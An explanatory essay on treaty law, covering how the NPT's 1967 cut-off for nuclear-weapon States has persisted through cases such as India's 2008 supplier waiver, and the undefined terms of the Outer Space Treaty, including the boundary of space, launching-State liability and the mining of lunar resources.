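Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but under the NPT only five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) are nuclear-weapon States. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later announced that it was leaving. South Africa built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined as a non-nuclear-weapon State. Other governments handled each case differently, but they never changed the definition in Article IX.

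| Country | Weapons | Position under the NPT | Main response of other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Tested in 1974 and 1998 | Never joined | Export controls, then an exemption from them in 2008 |
| Pakistan | Tested in 1998 | Never joined | Export controls, with no exemption |
| Israel | Undeclared | Never joined | Calls for a weapon-free zone in the Middle East |
| North Korea | First tested in 2006 | Announced its withdrawal in 2003 | UN sanctions |
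| South Africa | Built six devices and dismantled them | Joined in 1991 | Accepted it as an ordinary member |

### Pakistan and Israel

Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May 1998, about two weeks after India's second series of tests. On 6 June, *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security* condemned both countries' tests, urged them to stop their weapons programmes and join the NPT, and recalled that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon State. The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations. Pakistan has since unsuccessfully sought the kind of civil nuclear trade that India obtained in 2008. It still buys reactors from China, which says that an agreement from before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (described below) covers them.

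Israel secretly acquired the ability to build a nuclear device around 1967, according to the Arms Control Association. It has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons or acknowledged a test. Article IX requires a state to have exploded a device before the cut-off, so Israel would not qualify even under a much later date unless it announced a test. Israel does not ask for recognition, so the definition does it little harm. Its Arab neighbours object that they accepted the treaty's restrictions while Israel stayed out. The parties adopted the 1995 resolution on a weapon-free zone in the Middle East partly to win Arab support for extending the treaty. A new date that brought Israel in with its weapons would give Arab states more reason to object.

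### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993, after the IAEA began to suspect that it was hiding nuclear material. On 11 June, one day before the three-month notice period ended, it suspended the notice. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to give up its weapons programme, but that agreement collapsed in 2002. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because only one day of the old notice was left.

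The treaty does not provide for suspending a withdrawal notice, so there are at least three ways to read these events. If the 1993 notice was only paused, North Korea left on 11 January 2003. If the 2003 announcement counted as a new notice, it left in April. If neither notice was valid, it is still a party, and all its nuclear tests have violated the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* counts 190 parties, or 191 with North Korea, and notes that no definitive legal opinion exists. The UN and the IAEA have called on North Korea to return, which suggests they consider it outside the treaty.

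On any of these readings, North Korea is not a nuclear-weapon State and could take part in the treaty only if it gave up its weapons. The other parties worried less about its status than about departing members using technology they had acquired as members. Their 2005 review conference considered how to prevent this but ended without a substantive agreement.

### South Africa and the former Soviet republics

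South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. Two years later its government admitted that it had secretly built six nuclear devices and dismantled them before joining. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, promised in May 1992 to join as non-nuclear-weapon States. Ukraine was the last to join, in December 1994. All three could have argued that they inherited nuclear-weapon status from the Soviet Union, which had tested before 1967, but only Russia inherited it.

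The Arms Control Association reports that observers saw South Africa's decision to disarm and join the NPT as preparation for the end of apartheid rule. The treaty's rules do not seem to have been the main reason. But the decision had a lasting effect on the politics of the cut-off, because a country that gave up its nuclear weapons to join has good reason to oppose admitting another that kept them.

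### India's charge of discrimination

India objected in the 1960s that the treaty would let five countries keep their nuclear weapons with no deadline for disarmament while stopping others from acquiring them. In 1998, Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister that year, called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

China had made much the same complaint, calling the treaty discriminatory in 1968 and refusing to sign. It joined on 9 March 1992 as a nuclear-weapon State. Because China had tested before the cut-off, it could drop its objection and keep its weapons, while India would have had to give up its own to join.

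India described its 1974 test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. After further tests in 1998, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told parliament that India was a nuclear weapon state, and that this was "not a conferment that we seek". India therefore claimed the term without asking the NPT's parties to change their definition of it.

### The supplier controls

India made the plutonium for its 1974 device in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by tightening their rules. In September 1974 the IAEA published a "trigger list", in which a committee of exporters named the items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. In 1975 a group of exporters founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008). The Group gave its guidelines to the IAEA in January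 1978. They are voluntary, and the Group decides by consensus.

At first a buyer had to accept inspections only of what it imported. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted *full-scope safeguards*, which require a non-nuclear-weapon State to place all its nuclear activities under IAEA inspection before members sell it reactors or fuel. The guidelines take the term "non-nuclear-weapon State" from the NPT. India had nuclear weapons but first tested after the treaty's 1967 cut-off, so the guidelines treated it as a non-nuclear-weapon State that refused full inspection.

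American law used the same classification. The U.S. Senate (2006) recorded that the United States had ended nuclear cooperation with India after the first test. By copying the NPT's categories, export rules and national laws extended the effect of the cut-off well beyond the treaty. But governments could change those rules and laws without amending the treaty.

### The US-India agreement, 2005 to 2008

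On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would seek full civil nuclear trade. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* describes Bush's two promises, to ask Congress to adjust American law and to work with allies "to adjust international regimes". The process took more than three years:

1. In March 2006 India listed the nuclear facilities that it would classify as civilian and separate from its weapons programme.
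2. In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which allowed an agreement with India subject to conditions.
3. On 1 August 2008 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved an inspection agreement for the civilian facilities.
4. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards.
5. On 8 October Bush signed the law approving the US-India agreement. The two governments signed the agreement itself two days later.

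The US-India agreement avoids the question of India's status by describing the parties as "two States possessing advanced nuclear technology", a phrase that has no meaning under the NPT. India could accept it as recognition, and the United States could deny having recognised a sixth nuclear-weapon State.

The suppliers' decision was the hardest step. Their first meeting on the American draft ended on 22 August without agreement, and they met again in Vienna on 4 September. Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, reports that seven countries still opposed the exemption at the end of the first day. On the second day, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated in a statement that India would continue its voluntary moratorium on testing, which won over some of the seven. The remaining dispute was over whether the exemption should end all nuclear trade automatically if India tested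 again.

By the early hours of the third day, only Austria and Ireland were holding out, reportedly with Chinese encouragement. Bush reportedly telephoned President Hu Jintao, and the Chinese delegation stayed away from the final session. The Group then adopted the exemption by consensus. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of putting "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had opposed the deal.

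The final text does not automatically cut off trade after a test. If any member thinks circumstances require it, the members will meet and follow the Group's existing guidelines. Srivastava explains that these require members to decide by consensus whether to end trade. The consensus rule had allowed Austria and Ireland to delay the exemption, and it would now allow one member friendly to India to prevent a joint cut-off, though each member could still stop its own sales.

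American law is stricter. The Carnegie Endowment (2008), a think tank, pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to end exports if a non-nuclear-weapon State tests, unless the president grants a waiver. American companies could therefore lose sales that foreign competitors kept. Congress tried to limit this disadvantage in the 2008 law, which makes it US policy to try to stop other suppliers' transfers if the United States stops its own (text published by the GPO, the US government's printing office).

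### What India gained and what it lacks

The exemption, as reproduced in Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008), gave India these benefits:

- Members may sell it reactors, fuel and related technology for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards, without requiring inspection of everything else.
- They may also sell it equipment with both nuclear and other uses, for the same facilities.
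- The Group's chair consults India about changes to the guidelines.

In return, the members noted seven commitments India had made, including separating its civilian facilities, controlling its own nuclear exports, following the Group's guidelines and continuing its moratorium on testing. Srivastava calculated that 14 of India's 22 power reactors would come under permanent safeguards. The other eight and the weapons complex stayed outside those safeguards.

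India still lacks several things:

- **Status under the NPT.** The exemption does not call India a nuclear-weapon State, and the parties' obligations towards it have not changed. A nuclear-weapon State still may not help it make weapons.
- **Membership of the Group.** India has promised to follow guidelines that it has no vote on.
- **Access to sensitive technology.** The exemption left in place the Group's restrictions on equipment for enriching uranium and for extracting plutonium from used fuel, either of which can produce material for bombs. In 2011 the Group tightened these restrictions so that a buyer must be a party to the NPT.
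- **A guarantee of supply.** Members may sell to India, but none has to.

The United States announced in November 2010 that it would support India's full membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to a 2011 Congressional Research Service report. India applied in 2016, but all existing members must consent to a new one, and China has insisted that the Group first agree on how to treat applicants outside the NPT. Pakistan has also applied. If India joined first, it could veto Pakistan's application.

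India was still seeking membership of the 48-member Group in 2026. During a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, Slovakia repeated that it took a "constructive approach" to the application, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach*. India had already joined the three other main export control groups, which cover missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological materials, between 2016 and 2018. Joining them did not raise the question of its NPT status.

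Nuclear trade has grown slowly. In July 2026 Australia agreed to sell India uranium, 12 years after the two countries reached a nuclear agreement. India's position outside the NPT had long made uranium exporters cautious (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). The deal gives India access to the world's largest known uranium reserves (Mukherji, 2026, *Can Australian uranium fuel India's nuclear future without sparking arms race?*).

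Some of the obstacles were India's own laws. India Gazette's *India needs green bonds, blended finance and export credit support* reports that in December 2025 India repealed two that had discouraged private and foreign investment, including its 2010 law on liability for nuclear accidents.

### Did the exemption break the NPT?

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom argued that the exemption for India breached the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty requires safeguards on nuclear material that its parties export to non-nuclear-weapon States, but the exemption meets this requirement because it covers only inspected facilities. Critics have a stronger argument based on the 1995 review and extension conference, where the parties agreed that new supply arrangements should require full-scope safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, neither of which India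 had accepted. However, the 1995 agreement was a political commitment and not part of the treaty's text.

Critics also argued that imported fuel would free India's own uranium, which was then scarce, for making weapons. Inspections of civilian reactors cannot prevent this, because the uranium used for weapons never passes through those reactors. Supporters replied that bringing 14 reactors under permanent inspection was better than continuing the stalemate. The deal increased the share of India's programme under inspection but also made the rest easier to supply.

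### Why governments preferred an exception

According to Srivastava, the main reason for seeking an exemption was that the NPT "cannot be amended to admit India as a nuclear weapon state" and nobody could realistically expect India to disarm. Of the states with a veto over amendments, China, a close partner of Pakistan, would have been the most obvious candidate to use it.

The number of vetoes doesn't fully explain the choice. Any of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 45 members could have blocked the exemption, while only about thirty states could have blocked an amendment. The Group was still easier to persuade, partly because its members were exporters and several expected to sell to India. France already had plans to build six reactors there, and Russia four more. Iran, Pakistan and the Arab states were not members. The decision also needed no ratification, and because it applied only to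 India, it did not open any other part of the non-proliferation rules for negotiation.

Any new cut-off date that admitted India would have started an argument about whether to admit the next country.

| New cut-off date | Countries that would newly qualify |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1975 | India |
| 1 January 1999 | India and Pakistan |
| 1 January 2007 | India, Pakistan and North Korea |

A cut-off of 1975 would look as if it had been chosen for India, and Pakistan would object. A cut-off of 2007 would reward a country that built weapons after joining the treaty. Any change would also revive the incentive to test, which the drafters had removed by choosing a past date.

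Countries that had chosen not to build weapons would also have had reason to feel cheated. A secret 1963 Pentagon study, described by the Arms Control Association, identified eight countries that could probably produce nuclear weapons within ten years. Five of them (Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany) later joined the NPT without nuclear weapons. Critics of the 2008 exemption feared that even this limited step would encourage other countries to seek the same treatment. Pakistan did, but the Group has not exempted any other country.

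### The 2017 treaty

Many non-nuclear states wanted to remove the NPT's privileged category altogether. On 7 July 2017 they adopted the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty took effect in January 2021. It bans developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It also bans stationing them on a member's territory, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. The stationing ban settles a question about NATO's arrangements that the NPT left open.

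The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons applies the same prohibitions to every member. A country with nuclear weapons may join, but it must take them out of service immediately and destroy them by a deadline under a verified plan. The treaty's cut-off date, 7 July 2017, gives no country a privilege. A country that had weapons after that date and eliminated them before joining must let an international authority verify the elimination. Amendments need the votes of two thirds of the members, and no member has a veto.

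The treaty has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), which reproduces a UN report. These 101 states are a majority of the world's countries. But at least 47 of the 122 states that voted for the treaty have not become parties, and only one state has done so since September 2025.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear weapons ban treaty. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection, have stayed out too. The treaty's rules compete with the NPT's, but states can join it without leaving the NPT, and its supporters describe it as a way to carry out the NPT's disarmament article.

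Its first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa as conference president. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other states to join.

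The NPT's parties have not agreed on a review document for sixteen years, and their next conference is in 2031, according to Global Issues' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026). The newer treaty's members reached consensus on their declaration partly because the governments that would have opposed it had not joined.

### Legally locked or widely preferred?

The cut-off may have lasted because Article VIII made it nearly impossible to change, because almost every party preferred it to any available alternative, or both.

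The amendment rule affected how governments dealt with India. Srivastava's explanation shows that supporters of the deal treated the treaty text as fixed and looked for another route. The rule may also have discouraged governments from proposing amendments. No party appears to have formally proposed a later date, but this is weak evidence that the parties supported the 1967 date if they all expected such a proposal to fail.

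Decisions to which Article VIII did not apply provide better evidence. In 1998 the Security Council could have condemned the tests without mentioning status, but it unanimously reaffirmed that India and Pakistan could not be nuclear-weapon States. South Africa and the three former Soviet republics joined the NPT on its existing terms. The suppliers could have included some form of recognition in the 2008 exemption but did not. The states most dissatisfied with the NPT's two classes wrote a treaty that abolishes the privileged class instead of enlarging it.

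This evidence is imperfect because permanent members can veto Security Council resolutions, and one objector could have stopped the suppliers from granting recognition. But the decisions all favoured keeping the date, and moving it would have offended the five recognised powers, India's rivals and the countries that had given up weapons. The date would probably have survived even under simple majority rule, so it is a weaker case of entrenchment than its age and the amendment rule suggest.

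The privilege attached to the date is more clearly entrenched. In the 2017 vote, 122 governments were willing to reject a two-class system, at least in principle. The veto in Article VIII prevents them from removing that system from the NPT, and even without the veto, an amendment would not bind the five nuclear-weapon States against their will.

Article VIII also cannot stop a party from leaving. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has warned that some governments are "openly mulling" acquiring nuclear weapons. If one of them left the NPT and built a bomb, the 1967 date would still be in the treaty, and the number of nuclear-armed states outside it would rise to five.

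## Outer space law: terms left undefined

In late 1966, while American and Soviet negotiators worked on the NPT, other officials of the same two governments were finishing the Outer Space Treaty. It leaves several central terms open, whereas the NPT defines its privileged class by an exact date. The Outer Space Treaty does not define where outer space begins. It bans "national appropriation" of the Moon but does not settle whether a company may own the ice or metal it extracts there. A follow-up treaty of 1972, by contrast, defined "launching State" so firmly that no later event can change which states the term covers.

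### Two drafts and a declaration

The main ideas were older than the treaty. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly commended to governments the principles that outer space and celestial bodies are free for all states to explore and use, and that no state may appropriate them. It unanimously adopted a fuller Declaration of Legal Principles on 13 December 1963. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967), by two NASA lawyers, describes how these principles became a treaty.

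President Johnson called for a treaty on the Moon on 7 May 1966, and on 16 June both governments submitted drafts, the American one covering only celestial bodies and the Soviet one all of outer space. The 28-member legal subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) began discussing them in Geneva on 12 July. Several non-aligned and pro-Western delegations preferred the broader Soviet scope, and the United States accepted it. In return, the Soviet delegate agreed to consider American provisions on reporting scientific results and on access to all areas of the Moon.

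The first three articles came almost entirely from the Soviet draft, which largely repeated the 1963 declaration. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 19 December 1966, and sixty states signed it on 27 January 1967.

### Why the text stayed general

Delegates hurried because they expected American and Soviet astronauts to land on the Moon soon and wanted rules in place first. They aimed for "maximum results in a minimum time". For subjects that needed detailed rules, such as compensation for damage, they wrote a broad article and left the details to a later agreement. In the United Nations record of the 1966 session, one delegate praised the two drafts as "general enough to allow for future progress".

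The negotiators left out a procedure for settling disputes for the same reason. The American draft would have let parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice, while the Soviet draft asked them only to consult each other, and neither side pressed the point. A court can therefore give an undefined word a binding meaning only if the states in dispute agree to its jurisdiction in some other way.

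Some of these gaps were more deliberate than others. The word "appropriation" seems to have stayed undefined mostly because nobody stopped to define it. Delegates settled Article II, which bans national appropriation, after a few minutes of debate, and the two that later called the word vague did not get it changed. The missing boundary of outer space, by contrast, was a known problem. On 30 November 1966 the American ambassador to the United Nations, Arthur Goldberg, still listed the definition of outer space among the legal problems to resolve, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Eight days later the governments announced that they had agreed on the treaty, without a definition. The General Assembly asked COPUOS to study the question separately.

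### Where outer space begins

The boundary matters because a state controls the airspace above its territory and may refuse entry to foreign aircraft, but has no such right in outer space. A foreign rocket plane crossing a country at a height of 90 km would need that country's permission if outer space begins at 100 km, but not if it begins at 80 km.

When the subcommittee took up the question in June 1967, the American delegation brought a confidential position paper, *Definition of Outer Space* (1967). The paper argued against drawing a line on technical grounds, since aircraft were flying higher, satellites might come to fly lower, and one craft might some day do both. It also gave a strategic reason. Spacecraft returning from orbit pass through low altitudes, and the Soviet Union, with its large territory and no neighbours to the north, might find it easier than the United States to bring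 them down without crossing other countries. American officials feared that the Soviet Union might favour a high boundary, or leave the United States to oppose one alone. The paper instructed delegates to sound out the Soviet side "without giving an impression of undue concern".

The Soviet delegate was also cautious. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Eighty-Second Meeting* (1967), he called the problem extremely complex and noted that no state had yet proposed a specific boundary, which he attributed to scarce data. Australia doubted that one definition could serve every purpose. Canada wanted any boundary to be as low as possible, to avoid hindering exploration, and a right of transit for descending spacecraft.

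The Soviet Union later changed its position and proposed that states agree on a boundary no higher than 110 km above sea level. Under the proposal, every country's spacecraft would also have the right to pass over other countries on the way to orbit and back. This right addressed the concern about re-entry in the American paper, but the United States still did not want a boundary.

### The case for 100 km and the case for 80 km

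The best-known proposal is 100 km, often called the Kármán line after the engineer Theodore von Kármán. The reasoning starts from how aircraft fly. A wing's lift grows with the density of the air and with the square of the aircraft's speed, so in thinner air an aircraft must fly faster to stay up:

v = v₀ √(ρ₀/ρ)

Here v₀ is the speed the aircraft needs at sea level, ρ₀ is the density of the air there, and ρ is the density higher up. At some height the required speed reaches about 7.8 km a second, which is fast enough to stay in orbit without wings. Above that height, flying on wings no longer makes sense.

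The height depends on the aircraft. The table applies the formula with standard figures for air density and the simplifying assumption that the wing works equally well at every speed.

| Speed needed at sea level | Roughly the speed of | How much thinner the air must be | Height at which the aircraft would need orbital speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 metres a second | An airliner as it lands | 12,000 times | About 69 km |
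| 30 metres a second | A light aircraft | 68,000 times | About 80 km |
| 5 metres a second | A human-powered aircraft | 2.4 million times | About 100 km |

On this reasoning, 100 km is higher than almost any real aircraft would justify. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, which certifies flight records, adopted the round number for convenience.

The argument for placing the boundary of space at about 80 km is based on how low a satellite can orbit. A satellite on a long elliptical orbit can dip to roughly that height and climb out again, but below it the air soon brings the satellite down. A satellite on a circular orbit, however, has to stay higher because it would be in the thin air all the time. The figure is also close to 50 miles, the height at which the American armed forces have awarded astronaut badges.

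Satellite records also show how quickly such a limit can go out of date. In 1967 the American paper put the lowest point any satellite had reached in orbit at about 80 miles (130 km). Canada described later cases in a debate recorded in *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (United Nations transcript, April 2026). A Chinese satellite had kept a nearly circular orbit at 124 km, and some objects had passed as low as 80 or 90 km, though a number of these were already on their way down. If the founders had set the boundary at the lowest orbit known in 1967, the Chinese satellite would have been flying in other countries' airspace.

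### Fifty-nine years of discussion

In that 2026 debate the United States told the subcommittee that the lack of a definition had caused no practical difficulties. Its aviation regulator had licensed more than 1,000 commercial launches and re-entries without one. Canada, which in 1967 had discussed the best height for a line, now opposed having one. It argued that space law and air law both regulate by function. Liability for a space object applies wherever the damage happens, and air law defines an aircraft by how it stays up, with no mention of altitude.

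Russia repeated the Soviet proposal and treated the boundary as part of a country's borders. Brazil said that governments were filling the gap with differing national laws. Denmark's space law, for example, puts the start of outer space at 100 km. Indonesia, Colombia and Ecuador also wanted a definition. All three had signed the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, which relied on the lack of a defined boundary.

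The American argument that no boundary is needed between airspace and outer space is strong for past activity. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Legal Subcommittee on its sixty-fourth session* (2025), the subcommittee's working group on the boundary still asks governments for any practical case that would require one, and nobody seems to have supplied a case that persuaded the others. The argument is weaker for the future, because tourist rockets and high-altitude platforms operate in or near the disputed zone, which most orbital flights stay well clear of.

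COPUOS decides by consensus, so any member that opposes a boundary between airspace and outer space can block one. Some of the opponents would also like to take the subject off the agenda, but the Group of 77 developing countries and China want to keep it there. The working group therefore went on meeting, but it took no new decisions in 2025 and planned to reconvene in 2027. The absence of a boundary is itself entrenched, because many members want a definition but the consensus rule lets a group of states deliberately prevent one. The United States was already trying to keep the boundary undefined in 1967.

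### "Launching State": responsibility fixed at launch

The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects (1972) filled in detail that the Outer Space Treaty had left for later. It makes the *launching State* liable for damage, and defines this as a State that launches a space object or procures its launch, or one from whose territory or facility the object is launched. A single satellite can therefore have several launching States, which are jointly liable. The convention has no rule for a later change of owner.

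Suppose a company in country A orders the launch of its satellite from a site in country B, and three years later sells the satellite, while it is in orbit, to a company in country C. Suppose also that A acknowledges that the order made A a launching State, which governments do not always do for private launches.

Suppose the satellite falls out of orbit and causes $60 million of damage in country D. D does not have to prove fault for damage on the ground, and it can claim the whole $60 million from either A or B. If B pays, it can recover a share from A, perhaps $30 million if they had agreed to split the cost equally. C owes nothing under the convention, although its company owned and operated the satellite.

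If the satellite instead hits one of D's satellites because C's company ignored a warning, D is worse off. In orbit, a launching State is liable only if it, or people for whom it is responsible, were at fault. A and B can argue that they are no longer responsible for a company in C, and C is not a launching State. D would have to rely on the more general rule in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state responsible for its own companies' activities in space and requires it to supervise them. D could argue that C failed to supervise its company.

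The sale also complicates registration. Under a 1975 convention, only a launching State may register a satellite, and under the Outer Space Treaty, the State of registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it. If A registered the satellite, A keeps legal authority over it even though a foreign company operates it from C.

The fixed definition protects victims. D always knows whom to approach, and an owner cannot shed liability for falling debris by selling an old satellite to a buyer in a country that could never pay. But A then has to either insure against the conduct of a company it does not regulate or stop the sale.

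Governments have used agreements to work around the rule that a launching State remains liable after a satellite is sold. The launching State can require the buyer's state to promise to repay it as a condition of the sale, though a state that suffers damage can still claim from the launching State. When the Dutch company New Skies took over satellites from Intelsat in 1998, the Netherlands accepted responsibility for their operation and jurisdiction over them but said that it was not their launching State. The General Assembly recommended in 2007 that governments report changes of supervision to the UN's register. In April 2026 the Netherlands told the legal subcommittee that transfers in orbit required "a fresh look" at how states carry out their obligations, according to a United Nations transcript, but it did not propose a new definition.

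No dispute has yet tested the rule for a satellite that changed owners. The best-known claim under the convention concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union had launched, owned and operated it, and paid C$3 million in 1981. It is hard to call the definition entrenched when no government has had to pay for damage caused by someone else's satellite and then tried to change the rule.

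### Does "appropriation" include what a miner digs up?

Article II, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*, bans national appropriation of outer space, including the Moon, by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means". A state clearly may not annex a crater, but the text does not distinguish between territory, such as the crater, and resources, such as the ice inside it.

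The drafting records support both sides of the dispute over whether the treaty allows mining. In 1966, most delegations appeared to agree with France that the right to "use" outer space, which Article I grants to everyone, included exploitation. France gave extracting minerals from the Moon as a possible example. But the Soviet delegate said the ban on national appropriation covered national claims based on any human activity. In July 1967, less than six months after the signing, Argentina told the subcommittee that intensive exploitation of the Moon would mean appropriating resources that belonged to mankind as a whole. It accepted that states might need a legal regime for mining, but wanted the subcommittee to create it first.

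Supporters of mining compare the Moon to the high seas, where a fishing crew owns its catch even though no state owns the water. The comparison is imperfect because fish reproduce, whereas a miner who empties an ice deposit has used it up for everyone else, which is close to what an owner could do. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept the lunar samples they brought back, and other states accepted this, but a few hundred kilograms of rock for research is a weak precedent for industrial extraction.

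COPUOS tried to settle the question with the Moon Agreement, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1979. It declares the Moon and its natural resources the "common heritage of mankind" and rules out ownership of resources "in place", meaning still in the ground. Its parties agree that, once mining is about to become feasible, they will set up an international regime to govern it and, among other purposes, share the benefits fairly. This again postponed the hardest decisions. American advocates of space settlement lobbied the Senate against the agreement because they feared that an international body would control mining and take much of the profit. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and the agreement has fewer than twenty parties. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024.

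The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 entitles US citizens who recover space resources to possess, own, transport, use and sell them, in accordance with US international obligations. It also states that the United States does not thereby claim sovereignty over any celestial body. Congress in effect adopted the fishing analogy by treating ownership of the material as separate from ownership of the place. Critics argue that a government can't give its citizens property rights over something it is itself barred from owning. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021.

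In October 2020, the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, principles for civil space exploration that are political commitments rather than a treaty. The signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. The word "inherently" leaves room for the view that some extraction could still violate Article II, for example if it involved fencing off the only good deposit. Signatories also expect to declare "safety zones" around their operations, where others should avoid disturbing their work.

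The Accords have spread quickly, from 54 signatories in May 2025 to 61 in April 2026, and Uzbekistan became the 77th on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). Signatories include some parties to the Moon Agreement, such as Australia and the Netherlands. The Dutch government still urges other states to ratify the Moon Agreement, so signing the Accords does not always mean giving up the idea of an international regime. Russia and China have signed neither the Accords nor the Moon Agreement.

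The Accords do not yet amount to an agreed reinterpretation of Article II. NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* lists 116 parties, so the Accords' 77 signatories would make up only about two thirds of the total even if all of them were parties. The other parties have not tacitly accepted the American reading either, since most of them are negotiating rules on the question in COPUOS.

### The working group on space resources

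The COPUOS working group on space resources has a five-year plan to produce non-binding recommended principles. Its vice-chair at the time, the Australian lawyer Steven Freeland, prepared a first draft, the United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025), dated 27 March. The group discussed it that May, then listed questions it still had to address, including definitions, the ban on appropriation, benefit-sharing and the role of private companies.

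The next version, the United Nations' *Updated Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities*, had two parts. The first contained concepts on which there seemed to be a common understanding "in general terms", at least at the level of headings, and the second contained possible additions. This was a practical way to continue, but agreement on headings can hide disagreement about the content under them.

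In April 2026 the group worked through the preamble, the definitions and the principles in order. Freeland, by then its chair, reported that a consolidated draft would follow by early September, that up to six more meetings would be held from 24 September, and that the group aimed to reach consensus by 2027, according to a third United Nations transcript. Members' goals differed widely at the same session. The United States said the existing legal framework was effective and no further binding agreements were necessary. Greece suggested that the group draw on the International Seabed Authority, which administers mining on the deep ocean floor, and on the ITU's management of frequencies.

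The group also depends on a committee that is struggling with its own procedure, and whose members will find it hard to agree on who may own lunar ice. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that COPUOS now has 110 members and that its June session failed to agree on a report, which left the committee and its subcommittees without an agreed agenda for 2027. Italy, as chair, was to seek agreement on an agenda by October. One of the year's disputes was over whether to write "developing countries" or, as the United States preferred, "countries in special situations".

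### An easy amendment rule that nobody has used

Article XV of the Outer Space Treaty allows any party to propose an amendment. An amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, but only for those that do (Arms Control Association, *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*). With 116 parties, 59 acceptances would be enough. No state has a veto, whereas roughly 34 states can veto an amendment to the NPT. Yet the parties have never amended the Outer Space Treaty.

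The amendment rule is part of the explanation. It is easy to satisfy because an amendment cannot bind a state that disagrees. If 59 parties accepted an amendment banning private ownership of extracted resources, it would enter into force, but the United States would stay outside it and American companies could go on under the 2015 law. An agreed boundary would have a similar weakness. A craft at 90 km could be in national airspace for the states that had accepted a 100 km line, while the others still recognised no line. On both questions, an amendment would have little effect unless the few states that conduct most spaceflight accepted it.

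Opening the treaty to amendment could also put provisions the parties value at risk. Article IV bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and other articles contain the duties on liability and supervision that national space laws now implement. In the April debates, many states described the UN space treaties as the foundation of space law. A conference on appropriation would invite proposals on weapons as well. No party seems to have tested this risk, so it is better treated as a fear that discourages proposals than as a proven barrier.

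Other routes were also easier than amending the treaty. Governments added separate conventions on rescue, liability and registration, and then turned to national laws, guidelines and the Accords. A state that wanted a legal basis for mining could write its own law within a year or two, without persuading 58 others. The states with the strongest interest in a clear rule on mining therefore lost their incentive to amend the treaty.

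### Whether vagueness helps a text last

Many lawyers attribute the treaty's long life to its general wording, which states can adapt to new facts without rewriting the text. The history of "appropriation" partly supports this. The word survived the change from government expeditions to private mining companies, and governments with opposite views on mining can all remain parties in good standing. If Article II had expressly banned ownership of extracted resources, the United States, which could withdraw on a year's notice, might have left by 2015. If it had expressly allowed ownership, some developing countries might never have joined.

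But precise wording has lasted as well. The definition of "launching State" has not changed since 1972, although it fits sales in orbit badly, and governments have dealt with the problem through contracts and declarations. Vague wording has also failed to win support. The Moon Agreement's "common heritage of mankind" is at least as open a phrase as "national appropriation", and the agreement left the mining regime for later, but the states with space programmes did not join. Opponents expected the open terms to be settled against their interests. The main space powers did not have this worry in 1967 because they expected their own practice to fill the gaps.

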